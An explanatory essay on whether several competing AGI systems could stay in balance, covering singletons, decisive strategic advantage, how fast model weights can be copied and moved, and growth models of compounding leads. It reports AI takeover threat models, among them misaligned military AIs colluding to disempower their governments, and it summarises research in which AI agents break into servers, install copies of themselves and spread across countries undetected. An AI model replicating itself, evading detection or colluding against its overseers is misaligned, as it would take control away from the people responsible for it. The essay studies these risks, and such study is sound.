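# Whether several competing AGI systems can stay in balance when copies move fast and small leads may grow

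## The question and the argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Several companies are trying to build one. The AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If more than one developer succeeds, the world will contain several AGI systems that answer to different owners, or to nobody. Those systems might hold each other in check for a long time, as great powers sometimes have. Or one might get slightly ahead, use its lead to get further ahead, and end up able to dictate to the rest.

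Part of the worry is that AI systems can be copied and moved quickly. A trained model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights, so copying the file copies the model. A datacenter on another continent can receive it within seconds or hours, whereas an army takes weeks to move. But the file does nothing until it runs on chips, and each running copy, called an instance, occupies some of those chips for as long as it runs. The number of instances an owner can run at once therefore depends on its compute, meaning its chips and the power to run them, rather than on how many copies of the weights it stores.

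### One power or several

A multipolar outcome is a lasting state in which several independent actors or AI systems hold substantial power and none can subdue the rest. In a unipolar outcome, one actor or system can overrule all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an actor a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as requiring a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, as would a moral code so widespread that everyone had an interest in following and enforcing it. Independent agents with clashing goals can live inside a singleton, just as they do inside a liberal state.

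Any singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which is Bostrom's main reason for thinking that one might be desirable. The main danger is that a bad singleton has no neighbours to overtake it, intervene, or take in its emigrants. Neither outcome is better by definition.

A unipolar outcome can come about by agreement, but the route that causes the most alarm is a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). The same essay notes that people who want their own country to win the race seldom use the term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of "robust military superiority", which is a lower bar, since a country can have a much stronger army than a nuclear rival and still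 be unable to disarm it. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sets a very high bar, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make.

### Five premises

The argument for a single winner goes like this:

1. An owner can copy an AI system, and move the copies, very fast.
2. Power turns into more power. Money buys chips, chips run more instances, and the instances earn money or do research that produces better AI.
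3. So a small lead grows.
4. A leader who is far enough ahead can disable its rivals.
5. It would choose to.

Premise 1 is about speed, and premises 2 and 3 are about compounding. The strongest form of compounding is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. If that process accelerates without outside help, people call it an intelligence explosion.

The argument against a stable balance depends on a lead that compounds faster than rivals can respond. Neither fast copying nor compounding is enough alone. If copying is instant but nothing compounds, two rivals can both fill their chips with copies in an afternoon, and the one that started with 10 per cent more chips still has 10 per cent more afterwards. Fast copying may even favour the follower, who needs only one successful theft to get the leader's model. If a lead compounds slowly, rivals have time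 to respond. An economy that grows at 4 per cent a year does pull away from one that grows at 3 per cent, but the ratio between them takes about 70 years to double, which gives the slower one decades to catch up.

Bostrom's version of the argument compares the leader's head start with the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, reports his estimate that leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the transition takes less time than that, the leader may finish before the runner-up begins. Even a runner-up that has already started could be far behind when the leader finishes, because progress is fastest near the end. The research organisation RAND has built an economic model of two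 competing economies to find out when feedback makes a temporary lead durable. RAND warns against both overreacting to a lead that would have passed and dismissing one that will last.

Disabling rivals (premise 4) is a separate step, and a large lead does not guarantee it. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, points out that countering a rival takes less than dominating it. A follower needs only enough capability to make the takeover fail, even if its technology falls short of the leader's best, and it can work on that while the leader is still turning a scientific breakthrough into usable power. Nuclear fission was discovered in 1938, but the first bomb was not built until 1945, and having it did not then give the United States control of the world.

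Takahashi has a more technical reason for doubting that a small lead is enough to dominate. To dominate other agents you have to predict what they will do, and many prediction problems grow exponentially harder as variables are added. Prediction then improves only logarithmically with compute, so a slight edge in foresight helps little, and a secure one takes orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else has. He accepts one exception, which is that a rival that gets a big enough lead by luck might turn it into permanent control before the others catch up.

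In a dissent that appears alongside Grace's summary, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a productivity gain of roughly 10,000-fold. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred-billion-dollar budget would need only a hundredfold gain. One commenter objected that conquest does not require outproducing the world, since a project could aim at a narrower target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to productive work than to war, so a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in taking everyone else's.

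Bostrom expects a leading superintelligence to be less inhibited than a human group about pressing its advantage (premise 5). Wu lists the human inhibitions: people are often content with limited gains, do not always maximise, are confused about their situation and have trouble coordinating. Wu accepts that these may be weaker in a machine, but notes that a system with several objectives might prefer another course to conquest. If people still control the system, they decide whether to press the advantage, and the machine's lack of inhibition matters only through the advice it gives and the orders it will carry out.

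### What would count as stable

People who disagree about whether a balance would be stable sometimes mean different things by "stable". They may mean that every rival survives, or that shares of power stay bounded, so that nobody drifts towards holding nearly everything. Or they may mean, as a nuclear strategist would, that nobody gains by striking first.

Either kind of stability can exist without the other. A small country's share of world output can shrink for a century without anyone invading it, provided that it stays hard to attack. Conversely, two rivals might hold equal and steady shares while each is able to destroy the other's datacenters in a surprise attack. Both know this, and the balance could end at any time. A growing lead (premise 3) therefore ends stability in the sense of bounded shares, but the weaker party survives unless the leader can also disable it and wants to.

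Wu claims only that competition between several AIs could last for a significant period. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable, because good enough surveillance would let it stop challengers before they became dangerous. If he is right, a balance between several powers has to survive every decade, because a single win by one of them would end it permanently. If the chance of collapse into one power were a constant 5 per cent per decade, with no way back, the chance of still having several would fall below half after about 140 years. But the risk need not stay constant. Takahashi distinguishes a world in which treaties or politics hold back a singleton that remains technically possible from an "ecosystem" of interdependent AIs in which improvement hits a ceiling before anyone can dominate. Treaties can break in any decade, whereas a true ceiling would bring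 the risk close to zero.

### Who the rivals are

The competitors could be states, companies, or AI systems acting for themselves, and a balance among one kind is little evidence of a balance among another. States have territory, armies and in some cases nuclear weapons. Companies have the models, but they operate under governments that can regulate or seize them, and Bostrom expects large powers to watch or take over the leading projects if they see an intelligence explosion coming. Cotra is less sure that governments would stay in control of the companies. She thinks that if one company's AI were so far ahead that only the same AI could defend against it, police and armed forces would depend on that company, which might also develop weapons that threaten the US military.

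AI systems that act for themselves complicate matters further. Cotra describes a case in which the American and Chinese militaries both rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The two systems might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their own goals differed. Until that happened, an observer who counted missiles and datacenters would have seen a balance between the two states.

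A million instances of one model may count as a single power because they have the same weights, and so much the same dispositions, and can work for the same principal. In a human organisation of that size, people leak secrets and pursue their own careers and grudges. Wu, following Bostrom, supposes that the parts of an AI system could share the aims of the whole, so that growth would not make them disloyal. That is an assumption about training, and identical weights do not guarantee it, because instances can receive different instructions and information.

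Who controls the instances matters at least as much. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different people would be using them for different ends. But a million instances rented to a million customers would act as one power if the developer had secretly trained them to put its orders first, or if the model had its own goals that overrode customers' instructions.

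Even a united swarm has physical limits. Signals travel no faster than light, and Takahashi cites theorems from distributed computing which show that separated machines cannot guarantee quick agreement when some of them may fail. Extra instances in distant places therefore cannot give unlimited advantage. On Earth, though, the unavoidable delay is a fraction of a second, which could decide a fight between automated defences but does little to stop one owner from running a campaign over weeks.

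### From the 2008 debate to the present

The dispute took its modern form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". The posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

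Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed something close to it in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before they came into general use, but it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a small team cannot get far ahead with a few big ideas.

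Hanson also listed what makes the best competitor in a field much better than the rest. The gap widens when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, when rivals share standards, and when they need inputs from each other. He observed that early life seems to have wiped out every alternative form of life, while farming and industry spread far more evenly, and he attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more in the later cases. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input, and thought that this, together with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers.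 They largely agreed on which factors mattered but not on how large they would be for AI, and that is still roughly the disagreement today.

*Superintelligence* gave the argument its standard vocabulary in 2014. Bostrom had already written in 2005 that Earth-originating intelligent life would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, citing the long progression from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, though he thought cryptography might make some centralised kinds harder to establish. The book's chapter on multipolar scenarios is largely about wages, capital and population growth in a world of cheap, copyable minds, but it ends with the question of whether one power could still emerge later. A second technological leap could reopen the race, groups of copies devoted to a common goal might grow into "superorganisms" without the internal conflicts that limit human organisations, or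 the powers might unite by treaty. A reader commenting on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* suggested that the book concentrates on singletons partly because a multipolar world might still become one, perhaps after decades or centuries, and partly because singletons are easier to analyse.

Cotra argues that once AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months can become a vast lead in capability. Others who expect one power to dominate doubt that hostile powers could keep improving their AI forever without one of them gaining a decisive edge and using it. Those who expect several powers to last reply that the race is close, that training a successor takes months, and that weaker systems can combine against the strongest. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the picture of a single titanic mind almost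 certainly wrong. Even if they are right, a single power could still dominate, because a singleton in Bostrom's sense can contain any number of minds.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suspects that unipolar outcomes seem natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. In *Distributed vs centralized agents*, he sketches an alternative in which agents want different things but share procedural values such as honesty. Shared values of this kind let a small town leave an honesty box unattended. He calls the ideal case a "coalitional" agent, as robust as a distributed group and as efficient as a centralised one. If such a code spread across the world and its followers enforced it, the result would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, though Ngo would presumably still call it a coalition.

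## Measurements of how fast an AI system can be copied and moved

How long a model takes to move depends mainly on the size of its weights (learned numbers) and the speed of the link. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, make a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 gigabits per second it takes about 13 minutes, and at 100 it takes 80 seconds.

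A terabyte is a realistic size for a leading model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so the best public guide is open-weight models, which anyone can download. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FlashBoot* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 805 gigabytes on disk, or about half a byte per parameter. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. During training, developers often store weights at two bytes each, so the same model can have files of very different sizes.

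| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit/s | At 10 gigabits/s | At 100 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 95 seconds | 10 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 805 GB | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes | 64 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

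The column that applies depends on where the model is going. A single network card inside a datacenter carries 400 gigabits per second, but the links between datacenters are much slower. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) notes that every level of AI networking has received investment except wide-area links, which still run on infrastructure sized for pre-AI traffic. It uses a dedicated 10-gigabit link for comparison.

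### Measured transfers

Engineers time transfers of a model's weights because slow transfers can delay reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training adjusts its weights according to the results. Many developers run the practice on one set of chips and the training on another. After each training step, the training chips send the new weights to the practice chips, which often sit idle until the weights arrive.

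In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed the copying of a 2.2-terabyte, trillion-parameter test model between two Amazon cloud regions. A full copy took 87.5 minutes, not counting the time to save the file at one end and load it at the other. Each of the eight receiving machines downloaded the whole file over a connection that peaked at 5 gigabits per second. If each had instead fetched a different eighth and passed it to the others over fast local links, the transfer between regions would have taken seven or eight minutes at the peak rate.

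*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that avoids the same waste. One group of chips fetches the weights from the other datacenter, and the remaining groups copy them locally from that group. With a 9-billion-parameter model and a 200-gigabit-per-second connection, the long-distance transfer took 2.5 seconds and the local transfers took 0.45 seconds. The file was about 20 gigabytes, so the long-distance transfer ran at about a third of the connection's rated speed. At that rate, a terabyte would take about two minutes.

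If the destination already holds an older version, the sender only needs to send what has changed. Jiang and colleagues found that one step of reinforcement learning changes about 1 to 2 per cent of the stored numbers, because most adjustments are so small that rounding removes them. By sending compressed changes, they cut the trillion-parameter update from 87.5 minutes to between 2.5 and 5 minutes, in tests that assumed a larger change of 3 to 5 per cent.

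*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, already has clusters in several places that rebuild the current weights from a chain of changes in ordinary cloud storage. According to *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, a page from Cursor's infrastructure vendor, Fireworks AI, the weights on Cursor's three or four clusters around the world stay within minutes of each other. An owner who expects to have to move a system in a hurry can also keep up-to-date copies in several datacenters, so that the long transfer is finished before the emergency starts.

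Within one datacenter, the times fall to seconds. In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) updated trillion-parameter models in 1.3 seconds by sending the weights from 256 training chips to 128 chips that run the model. Ye and colleagues needed about 3 seconds in a job with 1,024 chips. *SparseRL-Sync* reports that Moonshot's own software takes about 20 seconds to update the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 across thousands of chips, and *TENT* (2026) reports tens of seconds on a cluster of 256 chips.

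Each increase in link speed saves less time, because part of the time goes to preparing the data. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) calculates that an existing tool would take 8,741 seconds to send a 30-billion-parameter model from one cluster to another at 0.1 gigabits per second, 1,080 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, and 314 seconds at 10. Those figures fit a fixed overhead of about 230 seconds, regardless of link speed, plus a transfer time inversely proportional to link speed. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) found something similar inside a cluster, where 260 gigabytes crossed the network to each machine in about 0.7 seconds and most of the total time went to gathering, converting and loading the weights.

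### The steps of a move

Sending the file is only part of a move. The owner also has to find free chips at the destination, load the weights onto them, restore whatever the system was working on, and reconnect it to its data and tools.

Zhu and colleagues timed the loading step with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on four of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Existing software took 73 to 117 seconds to load the weights from disk. The hardware could have moved the same weights from main memory to the chips in about 1.2 seconds, but the software handles them as tens of thousands of separate pieces. When the researchers packed the weights into one continuous block, loading took 2.1 seconds, not counting about a minute to read the disk, which their system does in advance. They could also copy a running model to other machines in the same rack in 0.3 seconds. The usual communication software takes 10 to 110 seconds to set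 up the connections before any weights move.

A running model also keeps a working memory of each conversation or task. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* puts this at 10.7 gigabytes for one 70-billion-parameter design after about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). Sending it takes 9 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Often it is enough to send the text, which is only a few kilobytes, because the model can rebuild its working memory by rereading it.

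There is less evidence on how long reconnecting takes than on any other step. An agent halfway through a project depends on files, databases, passwords and other firms' services, and some of these may stop accepting it when it connects from a new address. None of these papers measures reconnection time, because they all study moves between clusters that the operators had already set up. A chatbot would need very little reconnecting. For an AI that runs a large company's operations, the data could take far longer to move than the weights. A petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of records takes more than nine days to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

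If the chips are ready and the data is in place, the slowest step is usually sending the weights between datacenters, which takes a few minutes to a few hours. Finding chips, when none are ready, is by far the slowest step, and may take minutes on a rental market or years if somebody has to build the datacenter.

### Copying adds no chips

NVIDIA's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Seven of them have 987 gigabytes, so a 1-terabyte model needs at least eight to hold its weights, and an owner with 100,000 such chips can load at most 12,500 copies. Each set of eight has 128 gigabytes left for working memory. That is enough for about a dozen short conversations at once if each takes 10.7 gigabytes, and for many more with newer model designs that store less per conversation.

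Newer chips hold more. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) gives about 298 gigabytes of memory for a GB300, so four of those could hold the terabyte. But each copy still needs enough chips to hold it, wherever it runs. When an owner moves a system between two of its datacenters, it frees chips in one and fills them in the other. When it duplicates the system, the new copy displaces whatever would otherwise have run on those chips. Either way, the owner has the same amount of compute as before. To get more, it has to use idle chips or buy, rent or capture others.

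Some chips sit idle, but someone else usually has priority on them. Ye and colleagues describe abundant spare capacity at ByteDance, which the company uses for the rollout stage of reinforcement learning, when the model practices tasks. If a higher-priority job needs those chips, the scheduler stops the work running on them without notice.

Renting chips works on a small scale. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, which are older chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An instance that takes up a terabyte would need thirteen of them and cost roughly $30 to $50 an hour, which a moderately successful criminal could afford. A hundred thousand instances would need 1.3 million chips, and it is hard to see who could rent out that many at short notice.

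Beyond that, an owner has to build a large datacenter, which normally takes years because it needs permits and a grid connection as well as a building full of chips. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory building. Even 122 days is about 2,000 times as long as the 87.5-minute transfer between Amazon's regions.

Fast copying changes how quickly an improvement spreads. A better model can replace the old one within minutes on every suitable chip its owner already has, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards. This is the main way that speed could help a leader pull further ahead, but a follower can do the same once it has an equally good model.

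### Why training runs are harder to move

A training run is much harder to move than the model it produces, because it needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results and work in step. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* describes a method for training trillion-parameter models that scales to 12,288 chips, about 1,500 times as many as the eight H200s that can hold a terabyte of weights.

Those chips often need fast connections as well. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 chips slows sharply once bandwidth falls below 200 gigabits per second. In its estimates, bandwidth has little effect on training xAI's Grok on 4,096 chips, so the need depends on how engineers have divided up the work. The paper also estimates that running a small model hardly depends on bandwidth.

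The saved state of a training run is also larger than the finished model, because it includes a record of how each weight has been changing. With the most common training method and the usual precision, it takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion parameters. Sending that much data at 10 gigabits per second takes about three hours. The new site doesn't need the same layout as the old one, since *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* saves its training state in a form that engineers can reload with the work divided differently. The main obstacle is finding another building with thousands of suitable chips that are already wired together and not in use.

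Reinforcement learning makes part of training easier to move. Its practice stage consists of running copies of the model, which can happen in datacenters other than the one that updates the weights, as it does at ByteDance and Cursor. Jiang and colleagues put this stage at over 70 per cent of the total time, and Ye and colleagues say it can exceed 90 per cent. A developer that lost access to one building could therefore continue much of this work elsewhere, if it still had one tightly connected cluster to update the weights.

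### Comparison with moving an army

A one-terabyte AI model could be sent from the United States to Saudi Arabia in minutes or hours. By comparison, the United States took more than five months to assemble the force of about half a million US troops that was in place there when the Gulf War began in January 1991. It started sending forces in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The first paratroopers arrived within days, but the tanks and most of the supplies went by sea.

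An army brings most of its equipment with it, but a model can move quickly only to places that already have chips ready to run it. If the chips have to be shipped, the move is as slow as moving any other freight. The speed also matters less if the system's task at the destination is physical, such as building a factory or directing troops, because arriving quickly doesn't make that work go faster. When the chips are ready and the task is digital, the model's speed advantage over an army is enormous, and an attacker can use it to strike from a new place just as a defender can use it to leave a threatened one.

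### Whether a model can copy itself

In all these measurements, a human owner decides to move the model and supplies the chips. A model that could copy itself onto other people's machines would not need its owner's decision, and the shortage of chips would limit it less.

In 2024 Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that AI agents could copy their own weights and start a new instance. In a 2025 follow-up, which Air and colleagues cite, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model succeeded in 70 per cent of trials when it had direct access to the target machine. An AI that spread without anyone's help would also have to obtain its weights, find a computer to run on, and keep running there, all of which are harder than copying the file.

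RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, tests these abilities separately, in 20 groups of tasks. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) follows 11 of the 20 task groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would have to complete every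 stage in sequence, undetected. For example, a model with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at the US group Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

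| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. The Claude and GPT models also had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results therefore measure the ability to break in and install a model. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. To replicate itself, a Claude or GPT model would first have to steal its weights from its developer's guarded servers.

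A model could in principle also replicate by training a successor on its own output. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried this with a very small language model of 0.6 billion parameters. The training took billions of tokens and days of chip time, and the successor acquired only part of the original model's knowledge. Hintze considers the method infeasible for large models at present.

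Air and colleagues also showed that the copies could go on to copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, then Finland, then India, with one prompt at the start and no human help after that. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The model ran on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so its weights would cross a 1-gigabit-per-second link in under 11 minutes. Unless the links were much slower, most of the time went to breaking into the machines and setting up the copies.

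The test servers were easy targets, each with a single simple weakness and none of the usual defences. They also had suitable chips, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with such chips. A program that doubled every hour would in theory go from one copy to over 16 million in a day, but it would run out of chips long before then. The strongest models in the test date from early 2026. Newer ones could presumably break into more servers, but that would not increase the number of servers with suitable chips.

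The outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate known kinds of attack. A criminal group can also rent chips, which removes the chip bottleneck on a small scale.

Researchers disagree about how easy it would be to detect an AI model spreading covertly. Hintze expects a current large model to be easy to detect because it uses so much storage and computing power. Air and colleagues are less confident, since large transfers and heavy chip use are routine in AI companies, and they cite a median of 10 days for a business to detect an intruder. Detection probably depends on the model's size. A model that fits on a single chip could go unnoticed for a while among a cloud provider's thousands of customers. One that needs eight chips or more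 per instance takes over an expensive server, and whoever pays for that server will want to know why it has slowed down.

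## Growth models of whether a lead widens or closes

Suppose two developers follow the same path of progress, with one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is always 2^3, or 8, times as capable. A shorter doubling time makes the ratio larger, but the ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does.

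The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises over time only if the percentage growth rate itself rises. If capability equals 1/m, where m is the number of months left before the blow-up date, when the formula reaches infinity, then a follower three months behind has m + 3 months left when the leader has m. The ratio is therefore (m + 3)/m, which is 1.25 when the leader has a year left, 4 with one month left, and 31 with a tenth of a month left.

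One equation covers all these cases. It sets the speed of improvement proportional to S^q, where S is the current level of capability and q measures how strongly each gain helps produce the next.

| q | Type of growth | What happens to a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Slowing in percentage terms | The ratio falls towards 1 (1.8 after one year, 1.1 after five) |
| 1 | Exponential | The ratio stays constant (1.19 or 8 in the examples above) |
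| 2 | Accelerating | The ratio rises without limit as the blow-up date approaches |

All three rows assume that the two developers have equal resources and neither copies nor obstructs the other, so the follower always reaches the leader's present level three months later. Real capability cannot become infinite. If progress hits a ceiling a tenth of a month before the leader's capability would become infinite, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's peaks at 31 and returns to 1 three months later. Acceleration on its own therefore gives the leader a large but brief advantage. To make it permanent, the leader has to use that time to stop its rival or acquire something the rival cannot get later.

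### Returns, cycle length and scale

Nobody knows whether q is above 1 for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the case that matters as a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs don't grow. In this loop, people and AI systems find better algorithms, which are combined with training compute to produce more capable AI.

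Past progress is weak evidence for a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because developers kept adding researchers and chips. If rapidly growing inputs produced only steady improvement, constant inputs would have produced a slowdown. The scaling laws for training also show diminishing returns, since each equal reduction in a model's error takes a larger increase in resources than the last. But this evidence comes mostly from a period when people did the research, and AI researchers might change the relationship.

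Even with good returns, a developer has to build an improvement into a working system before it can help to find the next one. If each new generation takes four months, a leader that is three months ahead is never more than one generation ahead. If each takes a week, the leader can be 13 generations ahead, which at a gain of 50 per cent per generation makes it almost 200 times as capable. To pull far ahead, a leader needs its capability to double in much less time than the length of its lead. Training a large model from scratch is slow, so a leader in a close race can fit few training runs into its lead. Changes to the software around a model take much less time, as would learning on the job if AI systems became good at it, though it is unclear how much either could improve capability without retraining.

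A leader could also grow faster simply because it is bigger. If the instances of one model do share aims, and can exchange their internal data directly, far faster than people can talk, an AI organisation might keep benefiting from growth at sizes where a human one would become unworkable. This would raise q for the economy as a whole as well as for research. But every developer's AI would have the same advantage, so it would favour the largest developer only if size still matters at that scale.

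### How much progress could fit into a lead

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far AI could improve its own software on a fixed stock of chips. The estimate starts from a company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

In their model, doubling the quality of the software doubles the amount of AI labour. The extra labour multiplies research output by 2^p, where p is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work or have to wait for chips to run experiments. Each doubling also makes good ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^b. Progress accelerates if p is greater than b, or in other words if the ratio r = p/b is greater than 1. (In the equation above, q = 1 + p − b.) If p is 0.6 and b is 0.5, then r is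 1.2 and each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. To rule that out, Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling on software quality and make r fall steadily to zero as software approaches it.

Their estimates for r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so they think acceleration is somewhat more likely than not. They expect full automation to initially multiply the pace of software progress by 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point.

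| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into a year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead has 1.8 times the effective compute of its rival. At three times that pace, the ratio would be 5.6, and at ten times, about 320. Davidson and Houlden do not expect progress to stay at 30 times the recent pace for a whole year without a radically new approach to AI.

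They describe the work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the distance to the ceiling is largely a guess. They also assume that AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Holding the number of chips fixed is a cautious choice, since a real developer would probably add more. But they leave out pauses for safety testing and legal review, which would slow a real developer down.

Cotra argues that this kind of acceleration can turn a lead of a few months into a vast lead in capability. Keeping several companies level might prevent this, but she thinks that it is hard to engineer and that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She suggests instead that governments require companies to sell any model they use internally. Rivals could then buy the leader's best AI, though the leader would still own the weights and the chips that run it.

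### Whether the time lead lasts

Faster progress may also reduce the amount of time by which the leader is ahead, which would weaken Cotra's argument. A 2019 argument by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had the same problem.

Kokotajlo supposed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. During the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could plausibly have conquered the world. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Nobody kept a 30-year lead in the industrial era, but spies and imitators had decades and whole economies to steal from, whereas a single company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

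*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) withdraws the argument because it confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. If everyone finds 10 ideas a year, a project with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead. If everyone finds 100 a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and a three-year lead requires 300.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap remains three seconds. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. A leader that produces only a small part of the world's progress would therefore struggle to keep its lead. A project that does not sell its innovations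 also gives up income that its rivals can invest.

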